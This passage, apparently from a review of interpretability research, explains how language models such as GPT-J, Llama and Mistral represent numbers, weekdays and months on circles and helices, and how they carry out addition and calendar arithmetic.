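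To add 15 to 27, we rotate each point for 27 by the corresponding angle for 15. In fractions of a turn, the angles for 27 at periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 are 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.27. Those for 15 are 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0.15. After dropping whole turns, the sums are 0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.42. The answer is therefore even, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, ends in 2, and is 42 on the circle of a hundred. The identities give the same result. At period 10, the point for 15 is (−1, 0), so

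cos = (−0.31)(−1) − (−0.95)(0) = 0.31

sin = (−0.95)(−1) + (−0.31)(0) = 0.95

which is the point at 0.2 of a turn.

If noise shifts every angle by 0.02 of a turn, the period-100 circle gives 44 instead of 42. On the period-10 circle, the same shift moves the point only a fifth of the distance between digits, so the nearest digit is still 2. Together the two circles give 42, because it is the only number near 44 that ends in 2.

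We can also score every candidate answer by adding the four cosines with equal weight, as in the modular model. The number 42 scores 4, while 32 and 52 score 3.81. Any number with a different last digit scores below 1.5, so an error of 10 is the easiest mistake to make. The number 142 also scores 4, because all four periods divide 100. Sums above 99 therefore require an additional feature, such as a linear coordinate for size.

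### Approximate size and exact remainders in GPT-2 XL

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found this division of labour in a pretrained model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". The operands went up to 260, and the model got 99.74% of the test problems right.

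Zhou and colleagues first converted the activations at intermediate layers directly into logits. Between layers 20 and 30, the top answer was rarely exact but often within 10 of the correct one. They then did the same for the output of each attention and perceptron layer. Some layers raised the logits of all numbers near the answer, which they call approximation. Others raised the logits of all numbers that leave a certain remainder when divided by a given number, which they call classification. For 15 + 93 = 108, for example, the perceptron in layer 33 raised the logits of even numbers. Across the test set, the strongest short periods were about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

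To test whether the model needs these components, they removed either the low frequencies, with periods longer than about 10, or the high frequencies, with periods of 10 or less. The table gives the accuracy after each removal.

| Frequencies removed | From attention layers | From perceptron layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.12% | 35.89% | 5.94% |
| High | 78.36% | 98.10% | 27.08% |

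The perceptron layers evidently supply most of the information about size, and the attention layers most of the information about remainders. But the perceptron layers must also hold some information about remainders, because removing their high frequencies lowers accuracy by under two points on its own and by 51 points when the attention layers have already lost theirs.

The errors also fit this account. Without low frequencies in the perceptron layers, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 and usually got the last digit right. Without high frequencies in attention, its errors were smaller than 6.

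Short periods aren't essential for addition, but they seem to make it more exact. GPT-2 XL trained from random weights on the same problems reached 94.44% accuracy without any clear Fourier features, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, reached only 53.95% when trained from random weights. When Zhou and colleagues gave it pretrained token embeddings and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs.

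A strong period in the embeddings does not guarantee that a model can use it. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network whose number embeddings had a strong period of 10, but a linear probe could not predict the last digit from those embeddings.

### The number helix in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested models without fine-tuning on all 10,000 sums of two integers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model they mainly studied, got 80.5% right. Pythia 6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

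They propose that the activation for a number a has the form

helix(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each T in 2, 5, 10, 100]

B(a) is a column of nine numbers, and each column of the matrix C is the direction in activation space that stores one of them. With one period, the shape is an ordinary helix. With four periods, the circles share a single linear axis, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a generalised helix. The sine with period 2 is zero for every integer, so only the other eight functions contribute.

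They chose the periods partly from the data and partly by assumption. A Fourier analysis of GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360 had clear peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, although the peak at 2 disappeared when they included 361. They chose 100 because the long periods were strong and our number system is decimal. They also limited the fit to numbers below 100 because GPT-J's main linear coordinate jumps there, which suggests that the model may represent three-digit numbers in a different space.

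To fit C, they reduced the activations to 100 principal components and used linear regression. They then used activation patching to test whether GPT-J uses the helix. If the prompt is 63 + 15, for example, they replace the activation for 63 with the helix's approximation of the activation for 27 and measure how much the logit for 42 rises. Kantamneni and Tegmark averaged this rise over 100 pairs of prompts and compared several replacements, taking the best layer for each:

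- the full activation: 8.34
- the helix: 7.21
- the four circles without the linear term: 6.83
- the first nine principal components: 6.13
- a polynomial with nine terms: 3.09

The helix achieved 86% of the effect of the full activation, mostly through the circles. It did better than nine principal components, even though they capture more of the variance than any other nine directions could, because it discards variance that matters little for addition. The helix still did better when the researchers fitted it on 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit just anything.

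The helix also did better than the principal components when GPT-J subtracted 23, but worse when the model multiplied by 1.5, divided by 5, or solved x − a = 0. Solving x − a = 0 only requires repeating a, so GPT-J must use some information outside the helix to reproduce a number.

### How GPT-J might add two helices

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with a version of the clock algorithm:

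1. It represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for a + b.
4. The perceptrons in layers 19 to 27, with some help from attention, turn that helix into logits.

The evidence for the sum helix is good. At some layers, replacing the last token's activation with the nine-term helix(a + b) restored the answer better than 27 principal components did. Patching attention heads also produced evidence for the copying step. Patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads gave about 84% of the effect of patching all of them, and 11 of those 20 mainly carry the separate helices for a and b.

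Kantamneni and Tegmark next fixed all but about 1% of the neurons in the perceptrons at their average values, and GPT-J still answered 80% of the prompts correctly. The inputs to the remaining 1% rise and fall with a, b and a + b, most often at the same four periods. When they replaced those inputs with values from a formula based on the helix, the model kept about three quarters of its performance. Neurons before layer 19 depend mainly on a and b separately, and later ones depend mainly on their sum.

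How GPT-J combines helix(a) and helix(b) into helix(a + b) remains unexplained. "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" suggests that the multilayer perceptrons use the angle-addition identities, but it does not isolate the multiplication. The presence of helix(a + b) is not enough to show that they use these identities, because the pizza algorithm also produces the cosine and sine of the sum. With the pizza algorithm, the size of each circle would depend on a − b, so telling the two methods apart would require testing for that dependence. GPT-J could also combine several methods.

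The sum helix had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the model's gated perceptrons may let it compute the sum in other ways. These layers multiply two weighted sums of their input, so they could in principle form the products in the identities directly. In the same model, Feucht and colleagues recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 for the sum. They also identified 28 neurons at layer 18 that fall into groups, with each group computing the sum for one period. Llama also uses these neurons for questions about months and weekdays.

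GPT-J may use circles as well as a linear coordinate because the line alone is too imprecise to separate neighboring integers such as 42 and 43. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to its number activations and then added numbers by adding their positions on the line. Despite the close fit (R² = 0.997), this method was right less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

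### Digit circles in Llama 3 and Mistral

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) describes the same kind of structure as one circle for each decimal digit. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers up to 2,000 and trained a circular probe for each digit, holding back 200 numbers for testing. The probes recovered every digit for 91% of numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In most other bases, accuracy was below 20%. A probe that used a single circle for the whole number was right less than 1% of the time.

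Llama has one token for each number up to 999, whereas Mistral splits numbers into single digits. Both models have digit circles, which suggests that the circles do not depend on the tokenizer separating the digits.

The units circle is the same as a Fourier feature with period 10, and both put 27 at 0.7 of a turn. The tens circle differs slightly from the period-100 circle. It puts 27 at 0.2 of a turn because the tens digit is 2, while the period-100 circle puts it at 0.27. The period-100 point moves a little with each integer, while the tens point stays at 0.2 from 20 to 29 and jumps to 0.3 at 30.

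A probe can't easily distinguish a circle for the tens digit from a circle with period 100. A wave with period 100 accounts for 97% of the variance in the tens digit's position on its circle. If we rotate the period-100 circle back by 0.045 of a turn, every number is closer to its own tens digit than to any other. Without noise, a probe could therefore read the tens digit perfectly from a helix with no separate circle for the digit. The difference should be clearest at pairs such as 29 and 30, which are a tenth of a turn apart on the tens circle but a hundredth apart on the period-100 circle. The hundreds digit has the same relation to period 1,000, which is not included in the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to numbers below 100.

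Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses the digit circles. They gave it prompts of the form "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle at layer 3. Moving the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. Llama gave the exact intended number 10% of the time for tens and 15% for units and hundreds. About half of the answers were exact or close, for example with the digit changed but off by one. A comparable intervention along a line succeeded less than 1% of the time.

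These results show that the circles influence the output, but most of the exact effect remains unexplained. One possible reason is that flipping the units digit changes whether a number is odd or even, while a separate period-2 feature might still indicate the original parity. This conflict cannot be the whole explanation, because flipping the tens digit does not create it and was no more successful. Levy and Geva suggest that the model has other representations of the number, or that some information moves on before layer 3.

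### Other models, larger numbers and tokenizers

Later studies tested whether the periodic code is common and how precisely it stores numbers. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, examined the embeddings of the integers 0 to 999 in Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. Each number has only one embedding, so they trained probes on some numbers and tested them on others. A probe based on sines and cosines identified the unseen numbers almost perfectly in most models and consistently did better than linear, logarithmic and binary probes.

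OLMo 2 32B was an exception. Its embeddings had little of the wave pattern and the probe performed poorly, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Accurate arithmetic therefore does not require periodic embeddings, although a model could still build periodic features in later layers.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the test to all layers of six models from the same three families. They used numbers in ordinary sentences about topics such as cooking and medicine. Their periodic probes usually recovered more than 90% of unseen numbers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one layer worked well on most other layers, except the first and last. Probes trained only on arithmetic prompts did not transfer well to ordinary text, so results from bare sums may not describe how a model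 represents numbers elsewhere.

Most of this work concerns numbers that fit into one token, which means numbers up to 361 in GPT-J, 557 in Pythia 6.9B and 999 in Llama 3. Larger numbers are split into several tokens, which the model has to combine. Levy and Geva's tests on Mistral and on Llama's four-digit numbers show that the model's representation of the last token can also contain the earlier digits. Fu and colleagues report that probes can recover remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 nearly perfectly, even for numbers of several tokens, in models of up to 671 billion parameters. Gemma 2 9B splits every number into digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that it must need extra steps to combine them, so their four-step algorithm cannot fully describe what the model does.

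### Arithmetic errors

If a model adds on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100, its most common error should be exactly 10. This was true of GPT-J, whose wrong numbers were 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the model was failing to carry, but answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the units digits required a carry. They trace these errors to the last step, because GPT-J's logits follow a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. The logits also tend to fall as numbers get larger, which would explain why low answers are more common.

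Zhou and colleagues found that multiples of 10 made up 93% of errors in GPT-J, 73% in the small model Phi-2, 87% in PaLM 2, and all of them in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Levy and Geva found that most of Llama 3 8B's errors when adding seven numbers were multiples of 10 or 100. These errors are limited evidence that models store digits on circles, because any method that handles digits separately will produce such errors when it gets one digit wrong.

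Kadlčík and colleagues tested the connection more directly by repairing embeddings. In Llama 3 1B, their probe decoded only four numbers incorrectly: 0, 4, 977 and 999. They adjusted those four embeddings until the probe decoded them correctly. The error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. The experiment is small, but it suggests that departures from the periodic pattern cause some mistakes. In larger Llama models, few or none of the errors involved poorly represented numbers.

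In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) examined 3,542 multiplication answers in which Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong. The wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% expected by chance. Scoring candidates as in the example above would produce a similar pattern, because at periods 2, 5 and 10 the highest-scoring wrong digits are 2 or 4 away from the correct one and so share its parity.

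However, Bolton and colleagues measured only the answers, and the effect does not appear in all models. It was weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B, at 69.5%, and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B. Gemma, like Qwen, splits numbers into single digits, so the tokenizer alone cannot explain the difference. Errors in long additions follow a different pattern. According to Bolton and colleagues, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that mistakes in ten-digit sums usually change a digit by one and cluster where a small disturbance would alter the carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark had ruled out carrying as the main cause of GPT-J's errors, but only for sums of two-digit numbers.

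## How Llama and Mistral do calendar arithmetic

Engels and colleagues showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B take the starting day or month from their circular representations when they answer questions such as which month is five months after October. Feucht and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B in more detail and found that it adds ordinary numbers, 10 + 5 = 15, and later converts 15 into March. It does not rotate October's point by five twelfths of a turn around the circle of months, which would resemble how small transformers trained on modular addition handle numbers.

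### How often the models are right

Engels and colleagues wrote 49 questions by pairing each day of the week with durations of one to seven days, and 144 by pairing each month with durations of one to twelve months. A typical prompt was "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". They compared only the logits of the seven days or the twelve months, so an answer was not marked wrong because some other word had a higher logit.

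| Model | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 scores close to chance although it has both circles. The two larger models make different kinds of mistakes. Mistral's wrong answers are usually one day or month too early (13 of 18 wrong weekdays and 17 of 19 wrong months). It also got all seven questions about "seven days" wrong, even though the answer is the starting day. Llama answered Tuesday or Thursday in 18 of its 20 weekday errors, which looks more like a bias toward those two words than an error in moving around a circle.

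Feucht and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B plainer questions, such as "What month is six months after August?". They added questions about the 24-hour clock and let the durations run to two full cycles. For durations of up to one cycle, the model got 82% of months, 92% of weekdays and 97% of hours right. Over the whole set, accuracy depended on whether the count passed the end of the year, week or day:

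| Task | Count stays within the cycle | Count passes the end |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

On a circle, moving forward four months is the same rotation from November as from January, so Feucht and colleagues infer that the model still has some notion of a first and a last month. This is weak evidence against rotation, because questions that pass the end of the cycle also tend to have longer durations, and because Llama 3 8B got 77 of the 78 month questions that pass December right with the prompts that Engels and colleagues used. The wording matters too. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on months fell from 81% to 19% when the question was about when a pregnant woman would give birth.

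Both teams also tested their models on explicit modular problems, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7, and the models did badly. Their ability to calculate with months and weekdays isn't a general skill at modular arithmetic.

### Changing the starting day on the circle

To test whether the circle affects the answer, Engels and colleagues changed a day's position on it and left the words of the prompt alone. They first collected the activations at the token that names the day and reduced them to five principal components. With only 49 prompts, a probe on all 4,096 entries could have fitted almost anything. On the five components they fitted a circular probe, the matrix P that minimises

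Σ ‖PWx − circle(d)‖²

where W projects the activation x onto the five components and circle(d) is the point for day d on a circle of radius 1.

Suppose the prompt names Monday and the experimenter wants Friday. With x̄ as the average activation over all the prompts, the new activation is

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(Friday) − PWx̄)

The bracketed term is the step from the average's position in the probe's plane to Friday's position. P⁺, the pseudoinverse of P, turns that step into a change in the five components, and Wᵀ turns it into a change in the full activation. The result has Friday's position on the circle and the average value of everything else. The averaging matters because other parts of the activation might also identify the day as Monday, and later layers could use those parts instead.

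The researchers copied nothing from a prompt about Friday. They used only the point where Friday ought to be on an ideal circle.

The researchers tried every other day in every weekday prompt and every other month in every month prompt, for a total of 294 and 1,584 interventions per layer, respectively. They measured the effect as the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer that fits the new day or month, so a negative number means the intervention worked. In the early layers of both models, changing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day or month, and the match was closest for weekdays.

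Changing the circle also usually worked better than replacing all five components. That comparison is a little unfair, because when the researchers replaced the five components, they left the rest of the activation unchanged, and it could still encode the old day. The interventions stopped working at around layers 15 to 17, where attention heads copy the day to the final token.

In Mistral, Engels and colleagues also tested positions that no weekday occupies, moving the point at layer 5 to 100 different angles and to distances from zero to twice the normal radius. The model's preferred answer depended on the angle, so doubling both coordinates leaves the day unchanged. This suggests that later layers treat the cosine and sine as a single feature. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* uses the same kind of prompt to examine whether an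 angle that falls between two days means anything to the model.

### Using the plane from the sparse autoencoder

The probe above comes from calendar questions, so it might reflect something specific to those prompts. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the weekday interventions in Mistral using the weekday plane from their layer 8 autoencoder, which they had trained on general text. They fitted a circular probe within this plane at layer 8, then used both probes at neighbouring layers without refitting.

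| Probe, fitted at layer 8 | Logit difference at layer 8 | Logit difference at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Five principal components | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Autoencoder's plane | −2.01 | −2.32 |

A difference of −2.58 makes the new answer about 13 times as probable as the old one, and −2.01 makes it about seven times as probable, so the ordinary probe is somewhat better at its own layer. Two layers earlier, it has no useful effect, while the autoencoder's plane works as well as before. The ordinary probe can use any combination of five components that suits layer 8, including combinations that represent something else at layer 6. Engels and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have found a "truer" feature, or at least a more robust one. They could test this on autoencoder clusters from only one layer of Mistral.

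### Where the answer first shows up

These interventions change an input to the calculation, and they would work however the model used that input. To see where the answer appears, Engels and colleagues looked at the final token, where the model predicts the next word. PCA showed no circle for the answer there. They then subtracted everything that a linear regression could predict from the starting day alone or the duration alone, leaving only what depended on the combination of the two. In Mistral at layer 25, the remainder formed a very clear circle, with the points ordered by answer.

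In both models, the answer emerged at around layers 20 to 25. The most important attention heads did not seem to supply it before layer 25, so Engels and colleagues concluded that the multilayer perceptrons compute it. They suggested that these perceptrons may run the clock or pizza algorithm on the calendar circle. But the circular arrangement of the answers shows only how the model stores them, and a different algorithm could produce the same circle.

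### Searching for each part of the calculation

Feucht and colleagues looked for that route with distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The researcher first writes a simple model of the calculation, whose variables here are a starting month, a duration and an answer. The researcher then uses gradient descent to search for a small subspace of the activation that holds one of these variables.

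The training uses pairs of prompts. Take "one month after July", whose answer is August, and a source prompt, "three months after January", whose answer is April. If we move only one piece of information from the source into the first prompt, its answer should change as follows:

- the starting month: one month after January, so February
- the duration: three months after July, so October
- the answer itself: April

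If h is the activation for the first prompt, h′ the one for the source, and the columns of R are k perpendicular unit vectors, the intervention is

h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

This swaps the part of the activation inside the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts R, but not the language model's weights, so that the swap produces the expected answer as often as possible. Feucht and colleagues trained a separate subspace for each task, each piece of information and each point in the network, using 3,584 pairs of prompts and testing on 512 others.

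In all four tasks, the pattern of swap results changed at the perceptron in layer 18 of 32. The table gives the share of swaps that produced the expected answer at the final token.

| Information swapped | Months | Weekdays | Hours | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value, before the perceptron | 93.4% | 98.7% | 94.0% | 61.7% |
| Duration, before the perceptron | 97.5% | 98.5% | 95.6% | 63.8% |
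| Answer, after the perceptron | 85.2% | 98.3% | 94.3% | 96.6% |

Success at swapping the starting month drops by about 80 points just after the perceptron, apparently because the layer has by then combined the month with the duration, leaving no separate month to swap. In ordinary addition, the two numbers are already partly mixed before layer 18.

A method trained to produce a result can do so in ways the model never uses. A subspace may combine a direction in which the activation varies without affecting the output with a dormant direction, in which variation would affect the output but normally doesn't occur. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed that a swap can carry variation from the first direction into the dormant one, and so appear to have found the information. The paper argues that subspaces of the residual stream are less prone to this. *Whose Effect Is It?*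 (2026) casts some doubt on this, because the residual-stream direction validated in the earlier paper has a larger effect than replacing the entire activation, when part of an activation should not have more effect than the whole.

Swapping the whole activation is therefore a useful check. In the weekday task, Feucht and colleagues found that such swaps at the final token transferred the duration correctly 81% of the time at layer 15, and transferred the answer from about layer 18 onward. These results agree with those from the trained subspaces. Whole-activation swaps cannot check the starting day in the same way at the final token, because the duration gets there first and a swap transfers it along with the starting day.

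The circular probes of Feucht and colleagues reliably detected a circle for the answer only from about layer 22, several layers after the answer becomes available. The researchers take this as a sign that layer 18 does not use the calendar circle. However, the probes used only the top five principal components, and in Mistral the regression found an answer circle that PCA had not shown. The probes could therefore have missed a circle at layer 18 in Llama. The main evidence against rotation comes from a different experiment.

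### Moving sums between calendar and addition prompts

If Llama computes six months after August as 6 + 8 = 14, the same layer 18 activation should produce 14 in an addition prompt and February in a question about months. Feucht and colleagues tested this by swapping activations between the two kinds of prompt, within the combined answer subspaces of both tasks. They had trained each task's subspace separately, so a false subspace that happened to work within one task would be unlikely to give the right result in another.

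When the activation from "6 + 8 =" was put into an unrelated month question, Llama tended to answer February. Swaps from addition to months worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly on its own, and swaps from addition worked at least 40% of the time for all three calendar tasks.

The researchers also did the reverse swap, putting the activation from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, and Llama answered 14 or 114. Across the month questions, over 60% of swaps produced the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and none produced the name of a month. Questions with the same month as their answer also gave different numbers. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months, but Llama still represents them differently at layer 18.

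This also explains many of the model's mistakes. Llama gives the wrong answer when asked for the month twenty months after October, but it may have computed 10 + 20 = 30 correctly. When Feucht and colleagues moved activations from wrongly answered month questions into addition prompts, the model produced the right sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, the error arises later, when the model turns the sum into a month.

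The extra 100, which Feucht and colleagues call an echo, fits the periodic code for numbers, in which 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. They suggest that Llama doesn't need to represent the hundreds digit in calendar questions because the sums are small. An addition prompt can have an answer above 100, and the transplanted activation doesn't rule that out.

The results for weekdays are less clear. When Feucht and colleagues moved weekday activations into addition prompts, the sums came out four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. In their steering experiments, the numbering that worked best had Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They suspect the problem is that weekdays have no agreed numbering, but they say they do not understand how Llama numbers them. Weekdays were also the exception in Gould and colleagues' study of Pythia-1.4B.

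### Steering months with number circles

Feucht and colleagues next trained probes for the number circles, that is, for the cosine and sine of a sum at each period. They trained the probes only on prompts like "8 + 5 =", then used them to change Llama's answers about months, weekdays and hours.

For "four months after March" the sum is 7, which leads to July. To get June, the experimenter moves every circle to the position for 6. At period T, if r is the point's original distance from the centre, the new position is

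αr · (cos(2π·6/T), sin(2π·6/T))

At period 5, for example, the point moves from two fifths of a turn to one fifth. The researchers did this at periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 for months, but only at 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays.

Averaged over all the prompts, the answers followed the new sum in every task, but this required enlarging the circles to ten times their natural size (a scaling factor of α = 10). Steering was also unreliable on single prompts. It worked for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January". *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the study by Goodfire, the interpretability company where it was carried out, says that the enlarged circles leave the story "compelling, but incomplete".

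The calendar circle in Mistral did not need to be enlarged, but the researchers also averaged out the rest of the activation there, which would have removed competing information. In Llama, the rest of the activation at layer 18 stayed in place and may still have pushed the answer toward the original month. The steering shows that directions learned from addition can control calendar answers, but not that circles of natural size are enough to determine them.

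### The 28 neurons that add

A perceptron layer in Llama is a sum of contributions from many neurons. Each neuron has three vectors, g, u and d, and adds

SiLU(g·h) × (u·h) × d

to the residual stream, where h is the layer's input. SiLU is a smooth function that keeps large positive values and suppresses negative ones. The vectors g and u determine what the neuron reads, and d determines where it writes.

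Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18 that write into the subspace for the answer to an addition. For each neuron, they projected its output vector d onto that subspace and divided the projection's length by d's full length. They kept the neurons with a ratio above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye, which left 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. The same procedure gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were already among the 28.

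They then set the 28 neurons to zero, and in a separate test set all the other neurons in the layer to zero instead.

| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons removed | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months, up to 12 | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours, up to 24 | 93% | 51% | 81% |

Removing these 28 neurons does far more damage than removing the other 99.8% of the layer. The weekday result also matters because Llama's numbering of weekdays was muddled. Whatever numbering it uses, it needs the same neurons to count forward from a given day. The drop from 95% to 86% on addition problems came mostly from those with two large numbers, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons with long periods.

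Each neuron's activity rises and falls with one period, and its output vector lies mostly in the plane for that same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 or by 10. The period-5 neurons therefore produce a combined vector at about two fifths of a turn, and the period-10 neurons produce one at about two tenths. No single neuron computes the sum. The two neurons with period 2 separate odd sums from even ones. When the researchers removed just those two, Llama shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

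The neurons also suggest how Llama combines its two inputs, the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not explain in GPT-J. In 17 of the 28 neurons for the hours task, one of g and u depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the duration. For example, one period-5 neuron multiplies a gate signal that responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five by a second signal that responds when the duration is 1, 6, 11 and so on.

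A product like this is what the angle-addition identities call for, but one product is not enough:

cos x · cos y = ½cos(x + y) + ½cos(x − y)

It mixes the sum with the difference. Several neurons with different phases can cancel the unwanted part, which may be one reason Llama has a group of them for each of the longer periods. In ordinary addition, all 28 neurons read both numbers through both vectors, so this explanation does not fit as well.

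### How both findings can be true

The two studies intervened at different points in the calculation. Engels and colleagues changed the starting day or month at its own token, in early layers, before the model had combined it with anything. Changing August to May shifts the answer by three months whether the model rotates around the circle or converts the month to a number and adds, because the number changes from 8 to 5. Their experiment shows that the circle carries the starting day or month into the calculation, but it doesn't distinguish between these two methods.

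Feucht and colleagues examined the final token, where the model adds on number circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than on a circle of twelve months. The calendar circle for the answer forms some layers later. This may be why the two studies place the answer at different depths. The sum is ready at layer 18, but a search for the calendar answer finds it around layers 20 to 25. Gupta and colleagues cite the result as a case where a model represents a concept on a circle without computing on that circle.

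By averaging out everything except the circle, Engels and colleagues would have removed any separate record that August is the eighth month, at least at that token and layer. The new answer still scored higher. If Llama 3 8B and Mistral also add ordinary numbers, their later layers must be able to work out a month's number from its position on the circle. Neither study shows how they would do this.

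### What the studies leave open

The detailed account of the addition covers only Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3 8B, a close relative, may well work the same way, but Mistral comes from another developer and splits numbers into single digits. No one has moved activations between month questions and additions in Mistral, so it could still compute its answers by rotating around the calendar circle, as Engels and colleagues suggested.

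Both studies also cover only counting forward. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions that require counting backwards, such as finding the month four months before July, or questions about the time between two dates.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, come closer to the second kind. In one of their prompts, a conference runs from January 13 to March 13, and the model has to say when an equally long one would end if it began on May 13. The model has to infer the two-month interval, which the prompt doesn't state. The researchers used every combination of the three months and split each activation at the final token into parts that depend on one month, on a particular pair, or on all three.

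In Llama 3.1 8B, the part for the first two months varied with the interval between them. Removing it reduced accuracy most at layers 15 to 17. From about layer 18, the model relied instead on the part that depends on all three months, which by then varied with the answer. Feucht and colleagues found the addition at the same depth. When Arora and colleagues replaced the interval from a month question with the matching interval from a question about clock times, they recovered much of the accuracy lost by removing it. They found a similar progression in six other models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families.

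The parts for the other two pairs of months were arranged by interval just as neatly, but removing them hardly changed the answers. Control prompts suggested that such patterns can arise simply because both months appear in the same text.

Arora and colleagues measured how closely the later part follows the answer modulo 12, but did not test whether it distinguishes a sum of 2 from a sum of 14. They also did not examine individual neurons. Their results therefore support the idea that the models share a sequence of steps, but do not specifically support the idea that the middle step is an ordinary sum.

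The last step in Llama 3.1 8B, from 14 to February, is also unexplained. The model could subtract 12 until the result is 12 or less, or it could have learned separately that 2, 14 and 26 all mean February. Learning each sum separately would be feasible, since the sums in the month questions go no higher than 36. Accuracy is 100% for sums up to 12, 68% for sums from 13 to 24, and 31% for sums from 25 to 36. This drop could mean that the model hasn't learned some of the rarer sums, or that it subtracts but often fails when it has to repeat the subtraction.

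## Whether the weekday circle is continuous or seven separate points

A plot of weekday activations shows seven clusters, one for each day name, with gaps between them. Drawing a circle through the clusters suggests that the gaps have a meaning too, so that midnight might lie between Tuesday and Wednesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta and colleagues use the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the idea that every point on the fitted shape corresponds to a meaningful value of the concept. They argue that supporting this assumption requires evidence that some inputs produce activations in the gaps, and that the model responds to those activations as it would to an intermediate value.

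### Early and late on the same day

Engels and colleagues acknowledged that the days in their first plots sat at the corners of a heptagon, with almost nothing between them. Their definition of an irreducible feature doesn't require continuity, but they thought a continuous circle would look more like a representation of time itself.

Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases that combined "very early" or "very late" with each day. They projected the layer 30 activations onto the top two principal components of the activations for the day names alone. "Very early" moved each day towards the previous one, and "very late" moved it towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect. They concluded that the circle represents time as continuous.

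This brief test relied on plots to judge the shifts. It included no comparison with phrases unrelated to time and no intervention to check whether the shifts affected the output. The "weekend" point in Mistral's autoencoder plots does not show that the circle is continuous either, because it is only an eighth point, belonging to another word with its own place on the circle.

### Fitting a curve through seven averages

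Wurgaft and colleagues, in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steered Llama 3.1 8B through the gaps between weekdays. To find a path for steering, they asked the model 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the layer 28 activation at the last token, just before the model answers. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components and averaged those with the same correct answer, which gave one average per weekday, each from seven questions.

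They joined the averages with a periodic cubic spline. Between two consecutive days, each coordinate of the curve is a cubic polynomial:

s(t) = a + bt + ct² + et³

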